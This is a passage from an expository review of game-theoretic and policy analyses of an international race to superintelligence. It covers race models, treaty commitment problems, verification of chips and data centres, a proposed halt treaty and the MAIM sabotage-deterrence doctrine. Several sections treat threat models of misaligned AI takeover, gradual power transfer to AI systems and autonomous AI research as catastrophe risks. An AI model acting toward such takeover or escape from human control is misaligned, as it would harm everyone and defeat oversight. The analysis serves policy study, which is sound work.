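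These results assume that each firm can see what the other is doing. Fudenberg and Koh also consider firms whose new capabilities stay hidden for a fixed time before deployment. A firm that stops holding back can then build a lead before its rival notices, and it keeps that lead even if the rival starts racing too.

With a constant hazard of 0.9 and the other numbers unchanged, under their formula the firms can keep pacing only if capabilities stay hidden for less than about 0.61 units of time. With a hazard of 0.6, the limit falls to about 0.09. If the unit were a year, these limits would be about seven months and one month. Above a hazard of 1, the firms can keep pacing however long capabilities stay hidden, because neither would want to race even in secret.

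In the 2013 model, where each project chooses only once, seeing a rival's capability often makes a race more dangerous. In a longer race, a project can also respond when it sees a rival speed up, and if both projects expect this, they can both stay slow. So whether openness helps depends partly on how much time remains to respond.

### What a month of delay is worth

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates how much faster competing companies develop AI than they would under a rule that bound them all. The model covers the period between AI that automates machine learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Three identical companies each choose what fixed share of their computing power to devote to research that makes AI more capable. A slower company has more time for safety research before it reaches each new level of capability.

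A month of delay has a downside for a company, but it also makes the company safer. Gan measures safety by the cumulative hazard, *H*, where the probability of catastrophe is 1 − exp(−*H*). He then asks how much *H* must fall when all three companies delay by a month for the delay to be worthwhile to a company.

Under a common rule, another month of delay only postpones the companies' earnings, so a reduction of 0.0025 is enough to justify it. A company that waits alone postpones its own earnings just as long but removes only a third of the hazard that all three would remove together, which adds 0.005 to the reduction it requires. It also becomes less likely to win commercial leadership, which adds another 0.075. A racing company therefore accepts another month of delay only for a reduction of about 0.083, 33 times what a common rule requires.

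| | Computing power for capability research | Length of the period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racing companies | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Separate choices, no reward for being early | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Removing the reward for being early closes 91% of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule. But if the companies first take full account of the hazard each one adds, the risk falls from 75% to 33%, and removing the reward then closes only the remaining 39% of the gap. The two causes multiply each other, so the share due to each depends on which is removed first. Averaged over both orders, the reward accounts for 65% of the gap, or 44% if racing carries a 25% risk instead of 75%.

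These figures describe an invented scenario. The 75% risk and the 18 months come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumes that racing companies use half of their computing power for capability research, and then calculates how strongly the contest must reward speed for them to choose that share. Under that assumption, a one-year head start would multiply a company's odds of beating a given rival by 2.5. Because this figure is derived from an assumption about how companies behave, it does not show that real companies are in a race of this strength.

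In this model, one company's restraint reduces the danger, but not by much. If it cuts its research to the level a common rule would set, its rivals cut theirs from 50% to 35%, and the risk falls from 75% to 57%. If all three companies followed that rule, the risk would fall to 6%. The risk also rises with the number of companies, from 53% with two to 81% with four.

Requiring more safety work can also make companies race faster. If every company had to put 25% of its computing power into safety instead of 5%, the racing companies would raise their capability research from 50% to 75%. The risk would fall to 54%, compared with 4% if a common rule also limited their speed. Gan therefore expects that the White House Accord, which covers safety controls but does not limit speed, will not slow the race.

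Delay helps only because it allows more time for safety research. If knowledge about safety did not improve over time, slower development would only prolong the danger, and even companies under a common rule would not slow down.

### Why the models disagree

The four models differ in what they assume about danger, prizes and time.

| Model | Does one side's restraint reduce the danger? | What does the winner gain? | Can rivals respond later? |
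|---|---|---|---|
| Tan | No | Nearly everything | No |
| Roussel and colleagues | Yes, if the careful side wins anyway | Anything from nothing to everything | No |
| *Cooperating against Catastrophe* | Yes, if the leader slows down | Higher profits for as long as it is ahead | Yes |
| Gan | Yes, but most of the danger remains | Half of the industry's final value | No |

The first difference matters most. If a rival will build an equally dangerous AI at the same moment, a project cannot protect itself by holding back, so the size of the catastrophe is irrelevant to its choice. That assumption might hold in the last days of a close race, but it is less plausible years earlier, when one project's breakthroughs also speed up the others and every project can have accidents of its own.

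The size of the prize then determines how much danger a project will accept. The four papers assume a size or show results for a range of sizes, and none of them measures it.

The chance to respond also affects whether the race is a prisoner's dilemma or, as Katzke and Futerman argue, a trust dilemma. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, two firms that can see each other's capabilities are never in a prisoner's dilemma if they start level at the safe point. Either they both prefer the race, or they both prefer restraint and can sustain it. The dilemma arises when capabilities stay hidden for too long. Both firms would then be better off if both paced, but each would gain by secretly breaking away.

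The same race could change from a prisoner's dilemma to a stag hunt as the danger rises or the projects become easier to observe. A government that calls it a prisoner's dilemma is making claims about how dangerous haste is, how much it would lose by coming second and how quickly it could detect a rival's breakout, and any of these claims could be wrong.

### The case for racing

In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) reconstruct the case for racing before arguing against it. The case has four premises: AGI is feasible soon, whoever controls it first can dominate everyone else, a country's security depends on who that is, and some other country is racing or soon will be. They quote Leopold Aschenbrenner's claim that "the free world's very survival will be at stake". His 2024 essay on superintelligence reportedly influenced American officials. The heads of OpenAI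 and Anthropic have also said that democracies need to build AGI before authoritarian states do, though Anthropic's Dario Amodei has since called for a slower pace.

Three further arguments support haste. Safe AGI could cure diseases and make people richer, and delay would postpone those benefits. Safety researchers may need more advanced AI systems, both to study and to use as assistants, so slower progress in AI might also slow progress in safety. And in an intelligence explosion, a country that had fallen slightly behind could have no time to catch up.

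The case for hurrying, like the answer Chalmers heard at West Point, is strongest for a country that thinks defeat is nearly as bad as disaster. Suppose its enmity is 0.9, hurrying carries a 20% risk of disaster, and its rival is certain to hurry. In the two-project example, the country's expected payoff is 0.08 if it is careful and 0.35 if it hurries. Hurrying remains the better choice until the risk reaches 82%, so telling such a government that AI is dangerous may not change its mind.

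Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum first reply that racing creates several dangers at once. They list a takeover by misaligned AI, misuse of AGI by the people who control it, a preventive war, a series of disruptions that ends in collapse, and a gradual transfer of power to AI systems. These dangers rest on different assumptions, so someone who dismisses one still has to consider the others. For example, if haste added five independent risks of 6% each, the combined risk would be 27%. That is just enough to turn the prisoner's dilemma in the two-project example, with an enmity of 0.5, into a stag hunt.

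But not all of these dangers give a country a reason to hold back. If the winner misuses AGI, the loser suffers and the winner may not, so a government that fears misuse has more reason to race. The dangers that do give a country a reason to hold back are a misaligned AI and a war that one side starts to stop the other, because these threaten both sides.

The argument about safety research is stronger. If researchers can learn little from today's systems, a pause now adds little safety, as in Gan's model when waiting produces no new knowledge. However, this is a reason to build the systems that researchers need to study, not to deploy them before anyone has studied them.

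Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also doubt that the winner could dominate everyone else. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, which they wrote with Matthew Rendall, reports the political scientist James Fearon's view that nuclear states could keep a rival from disarming them by using countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome. If he is right, losing the race would be less terrible than advocates of racing assume. But the paper adds that states that feared losing their deterrent might strike early in a crisis, even if the fear was unfounded.

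The last premise, that a rival will race in any case, is the one a country can most easily make true by its own actions. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that racing might be justified if the opponent were certain to race, but they argue that this is not certain and that a country's conduct affects what its opponent does. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* says that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, and warns the United States against provoking it into doing so.

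The evidence about China is mixed. According to Roussel and colleagues, the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, pointed to plans by the head of the Chinese company Alibaba to pursue superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment. A company's plan doesn't show that its government has decided to race, but American companies have similar plans, and Chinese officials could take those as evidence that the US government is racing. Even if both governments would hold back when they trusted the other to do so, either could start the race by mistaking the plans of the other country's companies for its government's intentions.

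## Why are promises to slow down or share the prize hard to keep?

Two governments may both prefer restraint to a race, and know this about each other, yet still fail to reach an agreement. This is a commitment problem, in which a bargain that would benefit both sides fails because one of them will later gain by breaking it and cannot bind itself now to keep it.

A project that promises to slow down can carry on in secret, and if it builds superintelligence first, nobody can punish it for breaking its promise. A leading project can sincerely promise to share the gains, but once it has won, it needs nothing more from the projects it made the promise to.

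Fearon (1995) described both forms in *Rationalist Explanations for War*. War is costly, so two states should be able to find a settlement that both prefer to fighting. Fearon gave two main reasons why rational governments sometimes fail to do so. They may misjudge each other because they hide or exaggerate their strength and resolve. Or they may judge each other correctly but be unable to trust each other to keep the settlement, because no higher authority will enforce it.

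He illustrated the first form with two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but prefers peace to a gunfight. Without a sheriff, neither can credibly promise to leave the other alone. People often keep promises because cheats lose the benefits of future cooperation, but that threat doesn't deter the gunslingers because the victim would be dead and unable to retaliate.

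The same problem arises between states if attacking first brings a large enough advantage. Suppose two states are dividing something worth 1, and whichever attacks first has a 70% chance of winning all of it. If war does 0.15 worth of damage to each state, each will attack unless it gets at least 0.55, and no division can give both that much. If the damage to each is 0.25, each needs only 0.45, so neither will attack if they split it equally.

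Fearon doubted the extreme case had caused many wars. European leaders in 1914 apparently thought striking first gave a great advantage, but they had lived in peace for years with the same weapons. A decisive advantage in AI, if it is possible, would be closer to the gunslingers' situation than any of his historical examples.

He also thought that two states in a stag hunt could easily agree to cooperate by talking. If he is right, the trust dilemma that Katzke and Futerman describe should be much easier to escape than a prisoner's dilemma, as long as each government can tell that the other prefers restraint.

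### When does cheating pay?

Let *G* be what a project gains if it cheats and nobody stops it, *P* what it loses if its rival discovers the cheating in time, and *q* the chance of such a discovery. Cheating pays if

(1 − *q*)*G* > *qP*, or equivalently *q* < *G*/(*G* + *P*).

In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, with an enmity of 0.5 and a 10% risk from haste, hurrying in secret raises a project's expected payoff from 0.75 to 0.90, so *G* is 0.15. If its rival finds out in time and hurries too, the payoff falls to 0.675, so *P* is 0.075. A project therefore gains on average by cheating if the chance that its rival finds out in time is below two thirds.

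If enmity is 0.9 instead, a project gains by cheating unless that chance is at least 86%. If haste carries a 40% risk and enmity is 0.5, *G* is negative, so a project that trusts its rival has no reason to cheat even if nobody is monitoring it.

The chance that inspectors discover a secret project in time depends on how quickly they work and how long the project takes. Suppose that they are equally likely to discover it in any month, and that the rival then needs three months to catch up. The table uses the first set of payoffs.

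| Length of secret project | Average time to discovery | Chance of discovery in time | Expected gain from cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 12 months | 53% | +0.031 |
| 12 months | 6 months | 78% | −0.025 |
| 12 months | 3 months | 95% | −0.064 |
| 4 months | 3 months | 28% | +0.086 |
| 4 months | 1 month | 63% | +0.008 |
| 4 months | 2 weeks | 86% | −0.045 |

If a project takes a year, a cheater gains when inspectors need twelve months on average to discover it, but loses when they need six. Inspectors who need three months on average would easily deter a year-long project but not a four-month one. If AI speeds up research, a treaty that works at first may therefore stop working later, even if inspectors discover cheating just as quickly.

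Harsher penalties can make up for slow inspection, but only to a degree. To deter the four-month project when discovery takes three months on average, the penalty would have to be about five times as large, and other governments would have to be willing to impose it.

Weak inspection also tempts projects to cheat even when they would prefer to keep their promises. In the same example, a careful project expects only 0.45 if its rival cheats successfully, so it has a reason to cheat first if it suspects cheating. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* lists this temptation among the dangers of weak verification.

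### A promise from a rising power

The second form of the problem can arise without secrecy. Suppose two states divide something worth 1 a year, and both value each year's share at 90% of the previous year's. If they fought now, each would have an even chance of winning everything for good. From next year, one state will be stronger and would win a war 80% of the time. War would reduce the weaker state's payoff by 1.

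If the weaker state waits, its rising rival can demand 0.9 a year from then on, because the weaker state could get no more than the remaining 0.1 by fighting. Even if the rival gives up everything this year, the weaker state can expect only 1.9 in total, compared with 4 if it attacks now. Both would prefer a permanent equal split, worth 5 to each, but the rival cannot guarantee that it will still accept half next year.

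In Fearon's account, the weaker state attacks because it expects worse terms later, not because it expects an invasion. It need not think its rival is especially greedy, since almost any state would use its new strength to ask for more.

The essay *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* extends this argument to superintelligence. A country that breaks a treaty today may lose trade and allies, but a country with a decisive advantage could ignore such penalties. Other countries might accept a rival's superintelligence if they were certain of a share in the wealth it produced. Without that certainty, they might have reason to attack before the rival finished building it. The essay puts the chance of a decisive advantage at more than 50% for a country that develops superintelligence alone. That is a personal estimate, but even a much lower chance could worry a government whose independence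 was at stake.

Fearon pointed out that a rising state can avoid an attack by giving away some of its new strength. In the 18th and 19th centuries, European powers that gained territory sometimes let their rivals make matching gains. AI technology is easier to share than territory, because the leader still has it after giving it to others.

But some concessions make the problem worse. In 1939 Finland refused to give the Soviet Union a few small islands near Leningrad, partly because the Finns thought Stalin would use them to press for more. The Soviet Union then invaded. A laggard that stops its AI research makes a similar concession, because it will be weaker in every later negotiation. According to Fearon, such concessions lead to war only if even the smallest possible one sharply shifts the balance of power. AI projects might therefore find it easier to agree on a series of small, reversible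 steps than on a single permanent halt.

### Technology in return for restraint

*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), a preliminary draft from the Centre for the Governance of AI, analyzes a bargain in which the leader shares some of its technology and the laggard leaves the race.

In the model, two states make discoveries at random intervals. Each discovery is useful in itself and might be the breakthrough that decides the race. Research also sometimes causes accidents that harm both states. Under the agreement, only the leader does research. Whenever it makes a discovery, it gives the other state one older discovery, so the gap between them stays the same. If either state breaks the agreement, the race resumes.

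The laggard saves the cost of research and receives technology the leader has already tested. The leader knows it will reach the breakthrough first, and both states have fewer accidents. The leader has a reason to keep its promise because the laggard never falls further behind and can always rejoin the race.

An agreement in which the laggard gives up the race and the leader keeps sharing with it may hold only if the gap between them is the right size. In one example, it holds if the leader is two discoveries ahead. If the leader is only one ahead, the laggard has too good a chance of winning to give up. If the leader is three or more ahead, it isn't worried enough about the laggard to keep sharing. Lowering the stakes can also break the agreement. When Stafford and Trager reduced the penalty for losing from 4 to 1, the agreement failed at every gap because the leader had less reason to avoid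 a race.

Whether both states race also depends on how much ordinary discoveries are worth. If they are worth little, a state that is far enough behind stays out of the race, with or without a deal. If they are worth a great deal, both states race however large the gap between them.

Paying the laggard to stay out of the race often works less well than giving it technology. While the laggard stays out, the gap grows until it is no longer a threat and the leader can stop paying. The laggard expects this and rejoins the race while it still has a chance. The leader expects that and stops paying even earlier, so the deal may collapse before it begins. A single large payment fails too, because the laggard can take the money and keep racing. But regular payments can work if discoveries come so slowly that the laggard would be paid for a long time.

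Stafford and Trager also found that the bargain can survive without perfect monitoring. A laggard might not research in secret even if it could, because research costs money and an accident would reveal it. If the laggard can't see what the leader discovers, the leader can hand over a discovery at fixed intervals. But an unlucky leader may have nothing new to give, and the laggard can't tell bad luck from cheating.

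One historical example is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. By the end of 1966, the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed that it should ban the transfer of nuclear weapons technology to states without it. Many of those states objected to a permanent division between countries with the bomb and those without. The final treaty of 1968 promised them access to civilian nuclear technology. About 40 countries could build nuclear weapons, but only nine have done so.

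It is hard to tell how much of this success came from sharing technology. Alliances with nuclear powers also protected some of these countries, and some studies have found that countries receiving civilian nuclear help were more likely to seek weapons.

The bargain also leaves the breakthrough to the leader. In the model, the laggard receives nothing more after that, so it agrees only if it will probably have a long time to benefit from the shared technology first. That might be the case in the early years of a race, but it is unlikely in the last months before an intelligence explosion.

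### Pledging the prize

A windfall clause is a promise about the prize itself. Companies that sign one agree in advance to donate a large part of any enormous profits from AI to good causes. Bova and colleagues added this pledge to the 2013 race model. They use τ (tau) for the share of the prize that the winner must donate. If *d* measures how bad the projects consider the donation, from 0 (as good as winning the prize) to 1 (as bad as a disaster), the pledge lowers enmity from *e* to

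*e*(1 − τ)/(1 − τ*d*).

For example, take two projects with an enmity of 0.5, a μ of 2 and public capabilities. Without a pledge, the risk of disaster is 23%. If both pledge half the prize and *d* is 0.2, enmity falls to 0.28 and the risk to 13%. Each project's expected payoff rises from 0.58 to 0.67, even though the winner gives half the prize away.

Bova and colleagues found that projects have the most to gain from a pledge when the race is most dangerous. They also found that a project that signs before anyone knows who is ahead will rarely want to withdraw once it finds out. The pledge would take effect only if all competitors joined, to reassure projects that fear being the only ones to sign.

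But the winner does better by breaking its promise to share. In the example, a safe winner gets 0.9 if it keeps the promise and 1 if it breaks it. If the projects expect the winner to break it, they will behave as if there were no pledge, and the risk will go back up to 23%. Bova and colleagues call this lack of trust the largest concern, and note that a winner might even be powerful enough to disrupt legal proceedings.

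Companies are less tempted to break the promise if the money goes to causes they value. If *d* were 0, the winner would lose nothing by paying. A court could also enforce the promise against a company that was merely very rich, but not against one with a decisive advantage.

Rivals could instead build the AI together, so that all of them had it at the same time and depended less on a winner's promise to share it. But each member would have to trust whoever held the computers. A government could seize a data centre on its territory, and a member could copy the system and leave. The members could require everyone's consent before the system ran, but they would still need to check that nobody was running a copy elsewhere or had kept a second project at home.

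### Checking chips and data centres

*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) considers an agreement in which the United States and China would declare every training run that uses more than a set amount of computing power. Companies would keep tamper-evident records of how they used their chips. A joint body would compare the records with chip inventories and ask for access to a site if something looked wrong. Chips might eventually use cryptography to prove how much work they had done without revealing what the work was.

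The records that inspectors need can also reveal secrets, such as how a company trains its best models or how quickly a country could turn its computers to military work. Daley expects a vicious circle. Each government withholds information because it fears spying, which raises doubts about whether it is complying. Opponents of the treaty use those doubts to demand more intrusive inspections, which increase the fear of spying. Better AI tools for analyzing the records would help both inspectors and spies.

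The United States and the Soviet Union had a similar dispute in 1963 over a complete ban on nuclear tests. Seismologists could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so a ban would need inspections. Khrushchev offered three a year and the Americans wanted seven. Both numbers were political judgments about how much doubt to accept. The treaty they signed that year did not ban underground tests.

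Later inspections were more successful. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* compares systems for verifying bans on acquiring nuclear weapons, limits on American and Russian arsenals, and test bans. The strongest widely used system for each type of agreement has no known major failures, though few states are known to have attempted serious violations.

Under weaker systems, nuclear inspectors concentrated on sites that governments had declared and repeatedly missed secret ones. Iraq nearly built nuclear weapons despite inspections. Governments responded by making the inspections much stronger. The United States and the Soviet Union likewise accepted inspections of their intermediate-range missiles before inspections of their long-range ones.

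The same work therefore recommends starting with a limited inspection system for AI and developing ways to check chips without exposing their owners' secrets. This is sensible if governments have time to learn from mistakes. They could improve nuclear inspections after they failed in Iraq because Iraq's programme ended before it produced a weapon. If a secret AI project could gain a decisive advantage within months, governments might have no chance to correct a similar failure.

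### A treaty to stop superintelligence

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI (2026) propose a much stricter treaty. They think AI developers are not on course to learn how to control superintelligence before they build it. They want the United States and China to lead a coalition that would stop the development of superintelligence, perhaps for decades.

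| Operations used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² | No approval or monitoring |
| From 10²² to 10²⁴ | The coalition approves and monitors the training |
| Above 10²⁴ | Banned |

These limits are low. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, so the treaty would prohibit another run of that size. People could still use existing AI systems.

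To enforce the limits, the coalition would search for existing chips using sales records, electricity consumption, intelligence and whistleblowers' tips. It would track new chips from the factories and give inspectors continuous physical access to large data centres. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 AI chips outside a monitored site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. At 5 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second each, they would take about four years to reach the upper limit.

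The treaty would also ban research into more efficient training methods. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations to train today would take only 10²² a little over four years from now, and the same 16 chips could train it in about two weeks. They estimate that at most tens of thousands of people have the skills for this research, and suggest that governments could check compliance through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence.

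The coalition would first respond to violations with diplomatic pressure and economic sanctions, and could then disrupt the offending project. Countries outside the treaty would face strict controls on chip exports. Scher and colleagues think these measures are necessary because restraint by the leading countries alone would not last. An American pause might gain about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and a pause by both countries might gain a couple of years before someone else did.

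Letting countries keep their chips makes the treaty easier to accept, but a country that openly left could then start training again quickly. Without chips or chip factories, it might need a decade or more to rebuild them. In the cheating calculation, getting rid of the chips would make the forbidden project take longer, giving other governments more time to respond.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their treaty would mean giving up useful technology and the American lead, could leak secrets, and might give governments powers they could abuse. They also say that once AI can do much of its own development, limiting training would not be enough, because governments would also have to control how people use existing models. AI may be close to that stage, since Anthropic already delegates much of its research to AI.

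### The case against AI arms control

*Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake* (Dodge and Hochberg, 2026) argues that China would sign an AI treaty and then break it. American law would bind American companies, but the Chinese Communist Party could let Chinese companies ignore the rules. China is also behind in advanced models and chips, so it would benefit if a treaty slowed the United States.

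They also argue that inspectors would have nothing useful to count, because one AI model can do legal work, write fraudulent emails and help design proteins. Even chips, the most visible part of the industry, are hard to control. In February 2025, Singapore charged three men with fraud for allegedly misrepresenting where they were sending servers that contained restricted Nvidia chips. A Reuters review found that at least eleven Chinese organizations had sought access to restricted chips through cloud services. Dodge and Hochberg disclose that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, largely wrote this part of the article, which they edited.

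They want the United States and its allies to develop AI as quickly as possible and to deny China advanced chips, chipmaking tools and cloud access to such chips. They cite estimates that these controls could remain effective for five to ten years.

Journalists, courts and whistleblowers would make cheating on a treaty harder to hide in the United States than in China, so equal numbers of inspections would not give the two sides equal confidence. The treaty would need stronger inspections in China, and the Chinese government might refuse them.

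The evidence about smuggling is a less convincing argument against a treaty, because it also counts against the export controls that Dodge and Hochberg prefer. Those controls require governments to track the same chips, without inspectors inside China. A finished model can do almost anything, but Scher and colleagues would count chips and limit training runs, which are easier to observe. Such a treaty would do little to prevent people from misusing models that already exist.

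Dodge and Hochberg also compare AI treaties to the Treaty of Versailles, which limited Germany's armed forces after the First World War. The other countries knew that Germany was breaking the treaty but did not act, so the penalty for cheating was close to zero. Better chip inspections would not help if governments were equally unwilling to respond to violations.

Daley also argues that a leading government has little reason to let others monitor it if it expects a small lead to become a lasting monopoly. If it is unsure that the lead would last, it may accept monitoring in return for being warned of a rival's progress.

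Dodge and Hochberg assume that China would gain by cheating while the United States complied. That is true in a prisoner's dilemma but not in a stag hunt, and the race is a stag hunt only if both governments think haste is dangerous enough. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that neither government was worried enough in mid-2025 to agree to a halt.

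## Can threats of sabotage hold a leader back?

A government that cannot rely on a treaty might turn to threats. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose that states deter one another from racing to superintelligence by threatening to disable any project that comes too close. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. The name is modeled on mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which neither side attacks because the other could still destroy it in return.

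Hendrycks and colleagues argue that rivals have a reason to stop such a project whether its owner would control the superintelligence or lose control of it. They also think large AI projects are easy to sabotage and very hard to protect, so they expect the standoff to arise without a treaty. They cite as precedents that the United States considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s, and that the philosopher Bertrand Russell, usually a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union. But neither attack took place, which is also a reason to doubt that states would carry out such threats.

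*Superintelligence Strategy* describes a ladder of escalation that begins with espionage and continues through covert sabotage, open cyberattacks and physical attacks on data centres or their power supply. The last step is wider hostilities, including threats against targets unrelated to AI. If both sides know the steps in advance, each is less likely to mistake a limited attack for the start of a war. The standoff is meant to allow time for inspections and agreements, not to last for decades.

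### When would a state act?

Let *p* be the chance that a rival's project will end in dominance or disaster if nobody interferes. Let *L* be what the lagging state would then lose, and *C* the cost of acting, including any retaliation. If sabotage is certain to work, the lagging state should act when

*pL* > *C*, or equivalently *p* > *C*/*L*.

Suppose that *L* is 100 and *C* is 10, so the state acts if *p* is above 10%. The leader can continue ordinary AI work, which carries a 4% risk, or cross a red line, which raises the risk to 30%. The first row of the table shows this case, and each other row changes one number.

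| Situation | Expected loss if the leader holds back | Expected loss if it crosses the line | Cost of acting | What the lagging state does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sabotage has a moderate cost | 4 | 30 | 10 | Attacks only if the leader crosses |
| Only a physical attack would work | 4 | 30 | 40 | Never attacks |
| Sabotage is very cheap | 4 | 30 | 3 | Attacks in either case |
| Ordinary work looks dangerous | 15 | 30 | 10 | Attacks in either case |

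The threat deters the leader only in the first row. In the second, the leader can ignore it. In the last two, the leader gains nothing by holding back, and it has a reason to disable its rival's means of attack first.

Hendrycks and colleagues want states to get better at cyberattacks so that they don't have to resort to missiles. This improvement could move states from the second row to the first, but if sabotage became easy enough, it would move them to the third.

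Protecting a project can also provoke an attack. Suppose the leader starts to build an underground data centre that only a physical attack could disable, and such an attack would mean a loss of 40 for the lagging state. The lagging state thinks there is a 40% chance that the leader will cross the red line once the site is finished. Attacking at that point would do the lagging state more harm than good, so waiting carries an expected loss of 14.4. Attacking now carries a loss of 10, so the state attacks a leader that has not crossed the line. If the leader left its data centres exposed, the lagging state could wait and sabotage them only if the leader crossed the line, for an expected loss of 6.4.

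Hendrycks and colleagues therefore suggest an understanding that neither side will fortify its data centres. They base this on the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their defences against each other's missiles. They add that an underground site could take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one, which would give rivals years to interfere.

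But a project with weak defences is also easier to steal from. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) points out that security would have to be strong enough to keep out criminals and terrorists, yet weak enough for rival states to see and disrupt the work. Even if governments achieved this balance, it might not last, because each side would fix the weaknesses that the other had used. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that if projects became very hard to sabotage, only the threat of missile attack would remain, and the standoff would be dangerously unstable.

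### Would the leader stop?

Even a believable threat may not hold a leader back. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND object that a state that stops its project loses about as much as one whose project is sabotaged. If so, the leader might as well continue and hope that the sabotage fails.

MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) adds that sabotage would probably delay a project without ending it, because developers can return to an earlier copy of a damaged model. They would also probably notice a cyberattack on their hardware and stop it before it reached nearly all their machines. In war games about superintelligence, teams playing the United States and China often sabotaged each other, and both continued more slowly. These games are a small sample, and their results depend on what the players and organizers thought sabotage could do.

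A delay can still be useful if researchers spend the time on safety or governments spend it negotiating. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also doubt that deterrence would stop AI progress permanently, but they note that it would slow both sides, whereas a race speeds both up. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue similarly in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that a threat aimed at the riskiest methods might push a leader towards safer ones, and that a leader that spends heavily on fortifications has less to spend on research and reveals its intentions.

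A state could threaten something other than the AI project, to make defiance worse for the leader than stopping. But larger threats are harder to believe. Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, recalls Henry Kissinger's 1957 argument that threats of all-out nuclear war were not credible because carrying them out risked Armageddon. The United States then developed smaller nuclear options. The MAIM ladder also offers smaller options, but a determined leader could survive those most easily.

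### How the nuclear standoff differs

Wildeford argues in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work* that nuclear deterrence works partly because a nuclear attack is a clear red line. Hendrycks and Khoja propose fully automated AI research as the equivalent red line for AI, and say that disruption would be justified if a huge fleet of AI systems were designing their successors without people.

However, companies approach that line gradually. The share of research that Anthropic delegates to AI, for example, has grown over months, with no obvious moment for an attack. MIRI compares this to "salami slicing", in which a state advances in steps that are each too small to justify a response.

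Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a red line need not be precise. American generals have indicated that they might respond to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, without saying how destructive it would have to be, and rivals seem unwilling to test the threat. But a rival can easily avoid attacking a power grid, whereas an AI company approaches the line by improving its products and can learn little from a vague threat about when to stop. Miles Brundage, writing in the Perry World House and RAND collection, sees an important difference between a coalition that enforces agreed safety standards and a state that strikes because it is afraid. With agreed standards, the leader would at least know what it had to do to avoid an attack.

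Nuclear rivals and AI rivals also differ in their ability to strike back. A nuclear state with well-protected weapons can wait, because it could still retaliate after an attack. Tan calculates how much a successful first strike must be worth before a state would attempt it. If any strike brings a loss of 10 and a failed one brings a further loss of 100, the threshold is 37.5 when the strike has an 80% chance of disarming the enemy. It rises to 1,000 when that chance is only 10%. Tan argues that states in an AI race lack this protection, because the loser could not retaliate.

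Under MAIM, the lagging state must act before the leader finishes. Hendrycks and Khoja accept this and compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. They argue that MAIM works even if nobody can identify the saboteur, because the leader still risks losing its project. That is true, but the leader also cannot punish a saboteur it cannot identify. This makes sabotage less risky and gives the lagging state more reason to attack a project that is holding back.

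Karl Mueller, another contributor to the Perry World House and RAND collection, points out that even a leader that knew who was responsible might struggle to deter the attack. A state losing the race might accept damage to its own AI industry in exchange for damage to the leader's stronger one. To deter it, the leader would have to threaten something the lagging state valued more, which would carry a greater risk of escalation.

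After an attack, the victim also has to accept the loss without starting a war, and the saboteur must not use the delay to take the lead. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest placing data centres far from cities so that a physical attack would kill fewer people. This might make a war less likely, but it would do nothing to stop the saboteur from taking the lead.

The leader can also try to reassure its rival before any attack. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) adapts signalling games to model how a state could show that it would respect its rival's sovereignty even if it gained a decisive advantage. The state might accept a loss now, or a penalty that would apply only if it broke its word. The second kind of signal is weak if the advantage would also let the state escape the penalty.

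### Can states see enough to make the threat work?

Jason Ross Arnold, a political scientist, thinks the main weakness of MAIM is that states cannot observe each other's progress well enough. *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (Arnold, 2025) describes two possible errors. The United States might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service, mistake this for a superintelligence project, and attack. Or it might overlook a new method and do nothing while China moved decisively ahead.

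He gives several reasons to expect such errors. A state can see a rival's chips and data centres but not its better algorithms, and DeepSeek's R1 model surprised senior American officials. A breakthrough might also come too quickly for spies to report it and for leaders to respond. The work is spread over many companies and sites. And a state that spies on a rival to check its progress can also steal what it finds, so each side will try to keep the other out.

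False alarms can lead a state to sabotage a leader that is holding back. Suppose the lagging state thinks there is a 10% chance that the leader has crossed the red line. Its spies would detect a real crossing 80% of the time, but they would also raise a false alarm 20% of the time if the leader was holding back. After an alarm, the chance of a real crossing is 31%. With the earlier numbers, the expected loss from doing nothing is then 12, compared with 10 from sabotage, so the state attacks even though 69% of alarms are false. If spies or inspectors cut the false alarm rate to 5%, 36% of alarms would be false.

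A leader that expects false alarms may decide to strike first. Arnold describes a spiral in which each side expects to be attacked if it seems close to superintelligence, and concludes that it must attack its rival first.

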